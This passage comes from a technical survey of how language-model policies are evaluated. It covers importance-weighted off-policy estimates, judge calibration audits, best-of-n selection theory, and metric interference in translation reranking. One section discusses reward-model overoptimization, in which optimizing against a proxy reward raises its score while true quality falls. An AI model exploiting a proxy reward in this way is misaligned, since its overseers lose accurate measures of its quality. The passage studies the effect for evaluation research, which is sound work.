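| Parallel-universe prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Premium | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Misleading | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

The last column comes from a lower bound on the standard error of an importance-weighted estimate:

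$$\text{SE} \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta}}\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the new policy's responses that fall in some region, such as the one below the surprisal threshold, and $\beta$ is the logging policy's share. $\chi^2$ measures how uneven the weights are inside the region, and $\sigma$ is the smallest random variation in the grade of any one response there. The proof uses the average weight of the logged responses in the region. If the new policy puts 90% of its responses there and the logging policy puts only 19%, that average is 0.90/0.19, or nearly 5. Variance depends on squared weights, so an average this high raises it even if the weights are all equal.

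The bound is correct, but coverage explains little of the reported factors. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.9, the coverage term $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is 1.3 for the parallel-universe prompt, 1.8 for the misleading policy and 2.1 for the premium one. If the reported factor is the product of the bound's first two terms, the rest must come from uneven weights, which contribute a further factor of 47 for the parallel-universe prompt. Among the three policies that really differ from the logging policy, the parallel-universe prompt has the worst reported factor despite having the best coverage.

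Uneven weights can come from a real difference between policies or from errors in the log-probabilities, and the clone shows that the errors are large. The clone is the same model with the same prompt, so every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100%, but it was 26.2%. Random errors of about 8% in each token's probability would be enough to cause this in a 200-token response. The benchmark's log-probabilities came from a commercial service, and its paper lists nondeterminism and rounding as likely causes. Shen and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in training, where two software implementations of one model give different outputs for the same input. The clone's coverage measure was also 79.6%, when by construction it should be 90%.

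*Causal Judge Evaluation* acknowledges that it "cannot cleanly separate" bad log-probabilities from poor coverage. It argues that both matter, because stabilising the weights should have helped more if log-probabilities had been the only problem. But stabilisation creates another problem, because it chooses weights without penalising wrong estimates. It fits two step functions of the judge's score to the weights, one that never falls and one that never rises, mixes them with the constant weight 1, and picks the mixture whose estimate varies least. Constant weights have an effective sample size of 100%, but they return the logging policy's average regardless of which policy is being evaluated.

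The stabilised weights were close to constant. They can shift the estimate from the logging policy's average by at most the standard deviation of the weights multiplied by that of the scores. For the misleading policy, an ESS of 84.6% means the weights had a standard deviation of 0.43. The logging policy's scores were between 0 and 1 and averaged about 0.75, so their standard deviation was also at most 0.43. The estimate for the misleading policy therefore could not fall below about 0.56, though its true value was no higher than 0.48. Nearly constant weights also explain how an estimator could rank policies at chance yet have a typical error of only 0.025. The other policies all scored close to 0.75, so estimates near the logging policy's average were accurate to within a small error but did not show which policy was better.

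The bound does not describe this failure because it limits the variance of an estimate that uses the true weights, while the stabilised estimate has low variance but is biased. The bound is also uninformative if the grader always gives the same response the same score, because $\sigma$ is then zero.

A simulation in the same paper, where the weights were exact, gives the clearest evidence that length alone can make importance weighting fail. Artificial responses ran from 25 to 400 tokens. For medium and large differences between the policies, coverage fell from above 80% to below 1% as length increased, and the error of importance weighting grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5. The direct method's error stayed near 0.01. Quality depended only on the first token, so the log contained all the necessary information at every length. The weights failed because they also depended on hundreds of tokens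 that did not affect quality.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* recommends relying on logged responses only when target-typicality coverage is at least 70%. Low coverage is a useful warning, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the logged responses can be relied on. In the medicine example, policy A asks for the child's age 99% of the time and writes the stored cautious answer with probability 0.009. The answer's total surprisal is therefore 4.7 (in natural-log units). If the answer is 100 tokens long, that is under 0.05 per token, so it would count as typical of policy A even though A almost never gives it.

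### Auditing the judge on each new policy

Fresh responses solve the coverage problem and leave the problem of the grader. A calibration curve $f$, fitted to the logging policy's responses, may not suit a policy that writes differently. The error in the new policy's estimated value is exactly its *mean residual*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[q(x,y) - f(s(x,y))\big],$$

where $s$ is the cheap judge's score and $q$ the expensive grade. The *transport audit* in *Causal Judge Evaluation* buys expensive grades for a small sample of the new policy's responses and tests whether this mean is zero. If it isn't, the evaluator recalibrates or declines to report a value.

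The clone, the premium policy and the parallel-universe prompt passed. The misleading policy failed because the calibrated judge overrated it, with a mean residual of −0.31 on a scale of 0 to 1. It still ranked last, and the comparison between policies remained correct despite the error in its estimated value.

A second experiment used programming problems, where unit tests determined whether an answer was correct. GPT-4o mini judged code from several policies, including its own, after calibration on code from the larger GPT-4o. On its own code, the mean residual was −0.065. GPT-4o's programs passed 87.4% of the time and GPT-4o mini's 80.9%, so the calibrated judge missed the entire 6.5-point difference.

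The paper's explanation is that the judge prefers its own work, but a simpler one also fits. On code, the judge accepted correct programs only about 5 percentage points more often than broken ones. A judge that can barely tell the two apart will give every policy roughly the pass rate in its calibration data. This happened with a policy instructed to write buggy code, which got an estimate of 84% but passed only 56% of the time. The audit caught both errors, but a mean residual cannot show which cause produced it.

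The recommended audit takes 50 to 200 expensive labels per policy. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, 50 labels give an 80% chance of detecting an error of about 0.08, and 200 labels an error of about 0.04. Detecting an error of 0.02, a difference the benchmark is meant to measure, would take nearly 800 labels. The audit also checks only the average error, so a policy could pass even if its answers to medical questions are overrated and its answers about cooking are underrated.

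In the main experiment, scoring 5% of the logging policy's responses with GPT-5 and collecting cheap scores for all responses cost $4.05, compared with $55 for grading all five policies with GPT-5. With the full set of prompts, that budget was enough to rank 99% of pairs correctly. The audits cost about 10–20% extra at first. They also require new responses from the policy under test, so they are impossible in a study that uses only stored text.

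### Weights on rankings, meanings and tool choices

The benchmark's failure concerns weights on whole responses. Three other studies put the weights on something smaller.

In the setup used by Bhargava and colleagues, a logging policy draws $K$ of $L$ possible responses in order, and a person reranks them. A policy's value is the probability that its first response is the person's favourite. To evaluate a new policy, ordinary weighting divides its probability of producing the exact ordered list by the logging policy's probability of doing so. The alternative uses the probabilities of producing the same *set* in any order, on the assumption that the person's preference does not depend on the order shown. For example, if there are only two possible responses, both are on every list. If the logging policy splits its probability 50/50 between them and the new policy splits it 90/10, the two possible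 ordered lists get weights of 1.8 and 0.2. Both policies always produce the same set, so the set weight is 1.

Bhargava and colleagues treated the small model Phi-3 as the logging policy and evaluated mixtures of it with Llama 3 on 500 prompts from the Nectar dataset, each with seven stored responses from various models. Set weights gave the lowest errors whenever the list held more than two responses. With two, a learned reward model did well because the best responses were so evenly matched that predicting 50% was usually about right.

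The weights are well behaved because the method changes the quantity being estimated. It divides each policy's probabilities by their total over the seven stored responses, so the "value" is how well a policy would choose among seven texts that other models wrote. This is the right quantity for a system that chooses from a fixed list, but it leaves out everything outside the list for a system that writes its own answers.

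Xiang and colleagues keep the original question but replace the likelihoods with a measure of similarity in meaning. Their method, OTROPE, samples ungraded responses from the new policy, has small language models judge them, and corrects the judges' average using human grades on the old policy's responses. To decide how much each old response should count, it converts every prompt and response into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then looks for the weights that make the old responses resemble the new ones at the lowest total distance, a problem known as *optimal transport*. Because the weights can take any values that add up to one, the exact solution assigns each new response's share of the weight to the nearest old response. In practice, the algorithm spreads that share over several neighbours.

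One test of the method used human preferences to estimate a model's win rate against a pool of opponents. With GPT-4 as the new policy, the method's average error was 0.049, compared with 0.088 for doubly robust estimation and 0.414 for plain importance weighting. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the errors were 0.010, 0.065 and 0.272. The rival methods had to estimate their weights with a classifier because the models' likelihoods were unavailable, so the test did not compare the method against exact weights. Giving every old response equal weight produced an error of 0.086 for GPT-4, so the classifier's weights did not reduce the error.

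OTROPE's advantage was less certain in other tests. On RewardBench 2, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the new policy, its error was 0.103, with a standard deviation of 0.077 between runs, while doubly robust estimation had an error of 0.125. When simple word counts replaced the embeddings, doubly robust estimation had a lower error than OTROPE in one of four comparisons and tied in another. On a mixture of Claude and human responses, the judges without correction and the reweighted human grades without judges each had an error of about 0.26, while OTROPE, which combines the two, had an error of 0.071.

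OTROPE depends on a milder form of the smoothness assumption from the previous section. Responses with similar embeddings must have similar *judging errors*, but not necessarily similar quality. OTROPE also needs an old response near each new one. If the new policy asks clarifying questions and the old one never did, each clarifying question's weight still goes to the nearest old answer, however far away.

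Weights stay manageable without any such device when a policy has few options. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, studied a health coach built on a language model. At each turn, a policy chose one of eight actions, each combining a tool option (web search, running code, email or no tool) with a concise or detailed style. The same model wrote the text whatever the choice. If a logging policy picks evenly among eight actions, no weight can exceed 8. The real choices were less even, and Ozolcer and Bae capped weights at 50, but the cap applied to at most one of the 350 logged turns (0.29%).

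With the weights under control, the small dataset of seven students and 280 ratings still limited the estimates. Always using a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one. The intervals overlap, and the order depends on how much each part counts toward the total. On tool success and engagement alone, never using a tool scored higher, 0.328 against 0.229, and its estimated satisfaction was also slightly higher.

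The effect also varied between users, which the average doesn't show. Always using tools lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations for people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, but raised it by half a standard deviation for those with high literacy and low confidence. With seven students across four such groups, a typical group had only one or two people, so these figures are a reason to study subgroups but don't yet establish how they differ. Ozolcer and Bae also evaluated each turn separately, taking the conversation so far as given, so their estimates don't include how an earlier choice of tool would have changed what the user said next.

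## Mathematics of choosing the best of n responses

Importance weights on whole responses become extreme because nothing limits how much two language models can differ in the probability they assign to a long text. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, can make a response at most n times as likely as it was before. This limit makes best-of-n easy to analyse, and its formulas give a rough idea of how much optimization a reranking study applies.

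### Best-of-n as a policy

Drawing n responses and keeping one is a random procedure that ends in a single response, so it defines a policy of its own, $\pi^{(n)}$. To find its probabilities, replace each response's score with its percentile $u$, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. If ties are negligible, the percentile of one random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n responses falls below $u$ only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$. Differentiating gives a density of $n u^{n-1}$, so

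$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; n\,u(x,y)^{n-1}.$$

With n = 16, the top-scoring response becomes 16 times as likely and a median response about 2,000 times less likely.

The KL divergence from the reference policy is the average logarithm of that factor over the responses that best-of-n returns:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If the selector is also the judge, the best of $n$ responses beats one fresh sample from the reference policy with probability $n/(n+1)$, because each of the $n+1$ random responses is equally likely to score highest and best-of-$n$ selects from $n$ of them.

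| n | KL (nats) | Win rate, judged by the selector | Limit on quality gain (standard deviations) | Chance of returning a one-in-10,000 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 0.62 | 0.02% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.92 | 0.16% |
| 1,024 | 5.93 | 99.9% | 3.44 | 9.7% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 99.998% | 4.47 | 99.8% |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

Neither formula depends on the quality of the responses, so a selector that gave each response a random but fixed score would produce the same KL and 66.7% win rate, which is a pure case of evaluation leakage.

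The fourth column comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They prove that if response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no policy within $K$ nats of the reference can raise average quality by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Choosing between two samples therefore gains at most 0.62 standard deviations, however good the selector is.

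The last column is for a worthless type of response that the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts and that the selector scores above everything else. Best-of-2 returns it twice in 10,000 selections, so an evaluator would almost certainly miss it. Best-of-60,000 returns it almost every time. Choosing between two responses is therefore too little optimization to show what strong optimization would do with the same selector.

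OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* mentions that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before true quality started to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats.

### Short answers and borrowed pairs

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which many studies had treated as exact, is an upper bound. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula exceeds the true KL divergence by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. It is exact in the limit where the policy never writes the same response twice, and very nearly exact for ordinary paragraphs, because any particular paragraph has a tiny probability.

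The KL formula can be badly wrong for short answers. Suppose a policy has two equally likely replies and the selector prefers one. At most, best-of-n always returns the preferred reply, so the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The win rate against a fresh sample, counting ties as half, can't exceed 75% because the fresh sample is the same reply half the time. Beirami and colleagues found a clear gap between the formula and the true KL even at about 20 samples on prompts like "What is the capital of France?"

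Dataset pairs are a more serious problem for reranking studies, because both formulas require n independent samples from the same policy that the KL is measured against. Suppose a dataset pairs an answer from a large model with one from a small model. Choosing by coin flip favors neither answer, but half the chosen texts come from the large model, so the result may already be dozens of nats from the small one, and the figure of 0.19 doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if a curator picked a good answer and a bad one from a single model's outputs, because these are no longer random samples.

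The win rate also means something different for a stored pair. Best-of-2 wins two times in three because it is compared with a third, fresh response. In a stored pair, the chosen response can only be compared with the one the selector rejected, so it wins every time by the selector's scores.

### Reading the curve from a stored pool

An appendix to *WebGPT* (2021), which described an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, gives an efficient way to estimate best-of-$n$ performance from a stored pool of $N$ independent responses from the policy under test. The estimator averages the winner's grade over every possible subset of $n$ responses from the pool. Repeatedly drawing two responses and grading the winner would also measure best-of-2, but it wastes most of the text.

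Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool from the lowest selector score to the highest. The response at rank $i$ wins a subset if the other $n-1$ members all come from the $i-1$ responses below it, so its grade gets the weight

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Take $N = 4$ and n = 2, and suppose the responses, in order of selector score, have qualities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6. There are six possible pairs. The lowest-ranked response wins none of them, and the others win one, two and three. The estimate is

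$$\frac{0 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.3 + 2 \times 0.8 + 3 \times 0.6}{6} = 0.617.$$

The same four grades give 0.525 for n = 1, 0.65 for n = 3 and 0.60 for n = 4. The curve rises and then dips because the selector puts the 0.6 response above the 0.8 one. With one prompt this might be chance, so a study averages the curve over many prompts. *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the estimator as standard practice and points out that it saves effort mainly because testing another selector needs no further grades once someone has graded all $N$ responses.

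The estimator is unbiased for every n up to $N$, but it becomes noisier as n increases, because it goes from weighting every grade equally at n = 1 to using only one response per prompt at n = $N$.

Subsets of a fixed pool of $N$ responses can be used to estimate best-of-n only up to n = $N$, because a pool of four, for example, contains no subset of five. Drawing with replacement doesn't remove this limit. As n grows, the draws return the pool's top response more and more often, and the curve flattens at that response's grade. Real best-of-n would keep finding new responses with higher scores, and the pool can't show how good those responses would be. If a flaw occurs in one in 10,000 responses, a pool of 32 has a 99.7% chance of not containing it.

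The curve of response quality against n sometimes turns down before n reaches the size of the pool. In Frick and colleagues' pools of 32 responses, many reward models passed their peak on a set of programming problems, and choosing from more candidates then produced fewer correct programs. A downturn like this is good evidence against a selector, but a curve still rising at 32 shows only that any peak comes at a larger n.

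### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Finding the peak with human graders is expensive because each point on the curve needs many labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the graders with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the *gold reward model*, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90% of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

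The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the proxy score kept climbing. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two different curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. If a selector's curve peaked at n = 32, for example, the gain would fall to zero by about n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000 and tested it on new samples up to n = 60,000, where it held.

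Ordinary noise can't explain the fall in true score. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting responses that score one point higher on the proxy then raises the true score by half a point on average, so more selection still helps. The true score falls only if the proxy's errors get worse among the highest-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned from its training data that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

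Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to go past that peak, partly because KL also counts changes in wording that don't affect the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead, and reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare methods.

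Frick and colleagues justify their pools of 32 partly by saying that the KL is very similar to what PPO produces. By the formula, best-of-32 reaches 2.5 nats, well below the 10 nats in OpenAI's post and the 27 to 69 nats of the summarization models in *The Importance of Online Data*. Best-of-n and PPO would not be equivalent even at equal KL, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that a more accurate selector can be the worse training signal.

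The 2022 constants were measured on models of the GPT-3 generation, with a gold reward model standing in for human raters. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models resemble one another, so the gold model may share errors with its proxies. In that case, the measured score would peak at a larger n than true quality does.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to find out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Their limit on the quality gain is

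$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. If comparisons on one prompt taught the reward model nothing about the others, $p$ would be 1/1,000 and the limit would stop rising at 6.4 nats. Doubling the data would add only 0.7. Curves of this shape explained 97–99% of the variation in their experiments, for best-of-n as well as for a method that tilts the whole policy towards high scores.

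The proof treats the quality of each response as an independent random draw. It omits the shared features that let a reward model generalize to text unlike anything in its training data, so the 6.4 is only an illustration, not a rule for real systems.

### The dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal

If more samples eventually do harm, perhaps a better method could use the same samples and the same selector. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, concluded that one can. They measure success by average true quality $q$ and compare a method with any better policy $\pi^*$ that it might hope to match. The shortfall is the method's *regret*. Their results depend on the selector's squared error on the reference policy's responses and on a measure of coverage:

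$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(r(x,y) - q(x,y))^2\big], \qquad C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

No method can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. For best-of-n, leaving out constants and logarithms and putting quality on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove a bound of

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

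The first term shrinks because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The second grows because they are also more likely to include one that the selector badly overrates. Suppose responses of some type have probability $1/n$ and the selector overrates them by $a$. They add $a^2/n$ to the mean squared error, so $a$ can be as large as $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ if the mean squared error is limited to $\varepsilon^2$. Yet n samples include at least one such response about 63% of the time. For example, a selector that gives the one-in-10,000 flaw a score of 1 when its quality is 0, and scores everything else perfectly, has a root-mean-square error of just 0.01.

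The best compromise between the two terms gives a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas the theoretical limit is of order $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $C = 1$, these are about 0.05 and 0.01. Huang and colleagues prove that tuning n can't close this gap in general, because every n has a case with regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$. Best-of-n comes close to the limit if $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is never large for any response, but this is a strong assumption for long text, where the largest ratio can be enormous even if the average is modest.

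Their alternative, *inference-time pessimism*, picks a response with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so an extreme score brings only a limited advantage. The method reaches the limit, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of inference-time pessimism levelled off.

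Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favourable verdict. (Block is an author of both papers.) They measure success by win rate against the reference policy, with true quality as the judge. The selector's error, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, is the rate at which it puts two of the reference policy's responses in the wrong order, with half a point for a mistaken tie. For coverage they use

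$$\mathcal{E}_M = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\max\!\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - M,\ 0\right)\right],$$

the part of the better policy's probability that exceeds $M$ times the reference policy's. Up to logarithms, best-of-n has a regret of at most $n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_n$. They also prove that no method can guarantee less than the smallest value of $M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M$ over all $M$. A well-chosen n therefore makes best-of-n optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

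The theorems don't contradict each other, because they use different measures of error. Suppose 99% of a policy's responses have qualities spread between 0.50 and 0.51, and the remaining 1% have a quality of 1. Always returning a response of quality 0.51 gives a win rate of 99%, and always returning one of quality 1 gives 99.5%. The first barely improves average quality, while the second improves it by about 0.5. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare responses with large differences in quality, which have little effect on win rate.

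The assumptions about the selector also differ. A small squared error limits how wrong the scores can be, and a pessimistic method can use that limit. A small ordering error doesn't limit the size of any mistake, so the best achievable result is weaker. "Optimal" here means that no other method could guarantee more from the same information. Sriraman and Block show that Huang and colleagues' method can do arbitrarily worse than their own by win rate.

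The papers agree on two points. First, when quality is pass or fail, average quality and win rate are equivalent, and well-tuned best-of-n is optimal. Second, too large an n does harm under either measure. To prevent this, Sriraman and Block choose at random among the top $1/M$ of the samples. With $M = 16$ and 1,600 samples, they would pick one of the top 100. The one-in-10,000 flaw then comes up about 0.16% of the time, and drawing more samples doesn't make it more frequent.

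Whether to measure win rate or average quality depends on the evidence and on what is at stake. Sriraman and Block argue that numerical quality is artificial when people only compare responses, and Zhang and Ranganath's theorem about preference data supports this view. But a win rate counts a slightly clumsy answer and one that recommends a dangerous overdose as one loss each. For safety evaluations, average quality is the better target, provided someone can put defensible numbers on the harm.

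*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds the regret by the selector's largest error on any response instead of its average error. If no score is ever off by more than 0.05, best-of-n can't lose more than 0.1 to the selector's mistakes at any n. But no sample of responses can confirm a limit on the largest error. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) varies the method by prompt, selecting aggressively when very few responses score near the maximum and cautiously when many do. This beat fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests. It relies on the distribution of the selector's scores, which is easy to observe but doesn't show whether the highest scores are accurate.

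In these results, best-of-n is optimal only with the right n, which depends on errors that can't be detected from the selector's scores alone. An evaluator can look for the right n by independently grading a stored pool of $N$ responses and finding where the average grade of the selected response starts to fall as n increases, if it falls before n reaches $N$. With a stored pair, the evaluator can compare only n = 1 and n = 2.

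## Experiments in which the selector and the grader are related

A stored pool of responses is hard to grade independently, because the grader can make the same mistakes as the selector even when they are different models. To see how much this matters, suppose the selector's score is $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is a response's true quality, $E$ is the selector's error, and the two are independent standard normal variables.

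With best-of-16, the winner's score averages about 2.50, because the largest of 16 standard normal values averages 1.77 and $S$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. Quality and error have equal variance, so only 1.25 of that is a gain in true quality, and the rest is error in the winner's favour. A study that grades with its own selector therefore reports twice the real gain.

Now let a second grader score the winner as $Q + E'$, where $E'$ has the same spread as $E$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with it. The average gain it reports is

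$$\frac{1+\rho}{2} \times 2.50.$$

If the selector's and grader's errors are uncorrelated, the measured gain is 1.25, which is the true gain. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the measured gain is 1.87, about 50% too high. Using a different grader removes only the error that it doesn't share with the selector. The remaining overestimate of 0.62 doesn't shrink if we add prompts, or if we average ten graders whose errors each correlate at 0.5 with the selector's.

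Agreement between the selector and the grader can't reveal the problem either. In this example, their scores correlate at 0.75 across random responses. So would the scores of two more accurate scorers whose errors were unrelated and had a third the variance. Once rescaled to the same spread, the two pairs' scores would look identical before and after selection. The grader's reported gain would be correct for the more accurate pair, but the true gain for the original pair is two-thirds of the reported gain. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases.

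### Translation metrics as selectors and graders

Evaluation leakage is best measured in machine translation, a field with many automatic metrics and an established procedure for checking them with people. A translation system can sample a set of candidates $S$ and rerank them by *minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding, which uses the candidates themselves in place of a reference translation:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in S}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y' \in S} u(y, y').$$

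The metric $u$ compares two translations, so the method selects the candidate that most resembles the others on average. *Quality-estimation decoding* is a simpler method that uses best-of-n with a selector that scores each candidate against the source sentence, without a reference.

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro. They reranked the samples with one metric at a time and scored the winners with all the others, in 14 language pairs. The baseline was greedy decoding. Part of their grid of scores looks like this:

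| Selector | MetricX (lower is better) | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi23-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 76.8 | 57.2 |
| MetricX | **0.66** | 85.5 | 79.0 | 50.3 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | **89.9** | 80.8 | 50.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 1.43 | 86.6 | **85.5** | 51.7 |
| chrF | 1.54 | 82.6 | 77.6 | **58.6** |

The first three metrics are trained neural networks, while chrF counts the character sequences that a translation shares with a reference. In each column, the translations selected by that same metric have the best score. The XCOMET-XXL column also shows the effect of using a related selector. The score rose by 7.6 points when XCOMET-XXL itself was the selector, 4.3 with the related metric CometKiwi, 3.2 with MetricX, and only 0.3 with chrF.

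A study that selected with MetricX and graded with XCOMET-XXL would have followed the usual advice to grade with a different metric, and would have reported a gain of 3.2. To test whether such gains were real, Kovacs and colleagues collected professional-style error annotations for translations of 400 source passages in each of six language pairs. Raters marked every error, and each error received a penalty between 0 and 25 based on its type and severity. The same rater handled all the translations of a given passage, so a strict rater couldn't disadvantage one system.

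Reranking with a single neural metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases, including MetricX on Chinese–English, it was significantly worse, even though those translations scored significantly better than greedy ones on other neural metrics. On Chinese–English manuals, for example, the average penalty rose from 1.70 with greedy decoding to 2.60 with MetricX as the selector.

In one example, a seller who is asked whether an item has shipped answers "not yet" and adds that it can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation saying that the seller didn't have the item in stock. Human raters gave this translation a penalty of 11, compared with 1 for the greedy translation, but its MetricX error score was better, at 0.26 instead of 0.66. CometKiwi and another metric, COMET22, scored the mistranslation lower than the greedy translation. Kovacs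 and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding with a metric like MetricX ignores the source sentence, so a fluent mistake is selected if enough of the samples contain it.

The human evaluation compared the selected translations with greedy output, not with a random draw from the 128 samples. Selection by the metrics may have avoided the worst samples and still failed to beat greedy output, which is a strong default. Each translation also had only one rater.

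### Interference between metrics

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term *metric interference* for cases where the same or a related metric influences a system's output and then evaluates it. Their main experiment used 20 candidates per sentence from a 7-billion-parameter translation model. On English–Chinese, MBR decoding with the metric COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38, but lowered the neural metric BLEURT from 72.89 to 72.55 and chrF from 43.23 to 39.75. Selecting with BLEURT instead raised BLEURT from 72.89 to 74.33 and lowered COMET from 87.22 to 87.06.

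Language models acting as judges showed the same pattern on Chinese–English. When the judge Prometheus 2 selected the translations, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06. When a second judge, InstructScore, selected them, Prometheus 2's average rating rose only to 3.66. InstructScore's ratings also improved with either judge as the selector. COMET, a metric built for translation, fell from 81.58 to 80.78 with Prometheus 2 as the selector and to 81.00 with InstructScore.

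Pombal and colleagues compared score changes sentence by sentence. Between a large and a small translation model, with no interference, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on more than 70% of sentences. Between COMET-selected and greedy output, they agreed on about 63% and disagreed on roughly a third, mostly with COMET up and chrF down. Even where chrF didn't change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. People normally prefer the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time when scores differ by that much, but this rule no longer holds after selection. Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in the same direction, though less, and COMET's relation to human scores shifted too.

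Interference was weaker when a metric was used earlier in development. Pombal and colleagues also trained 2-billion-parameter models on 80,000 sentence pairs that a metric had picked from 10 million. Each model scored best on the metric that picked its data or on a closely related one, but nearly all the metrics scored models trained on filtered data above those trained on random data. The scores could therefore show that filtering helped, but not which filter was best.

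### A case where people confirmed the gain

Selection can produce a real improvement that also shows up in related metrics. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used a single selector, the quality-estimation metric KIWI22, and did not grade with it. They graded with six other metrics instead. For English–Japanese, four bilingual annotators also rated 50 passages for each of five model sizes.

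| Model size | Human rating, one sample | Human rating, best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The reference translations scored 73.5. The individual figures are rough because each cell has only 50 passages, and the 7-billion-parameter model's single samples scored below the 3-billion-parameter model's. Still, selection did better in all five comparisons, with very large gains for the small models.

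Much of the difference from Kovacs and colleagues' result probably comes from the baseline. Tan and colleagues compared the winner with one random sample at a temperature of 1, where small models often write poor translations that greedy decoding would avoid. A selector that only rejects bad samples will look very good against this baseline. The two studies also used different models, selectors and languages, so the baseline may not explain all of the difference.

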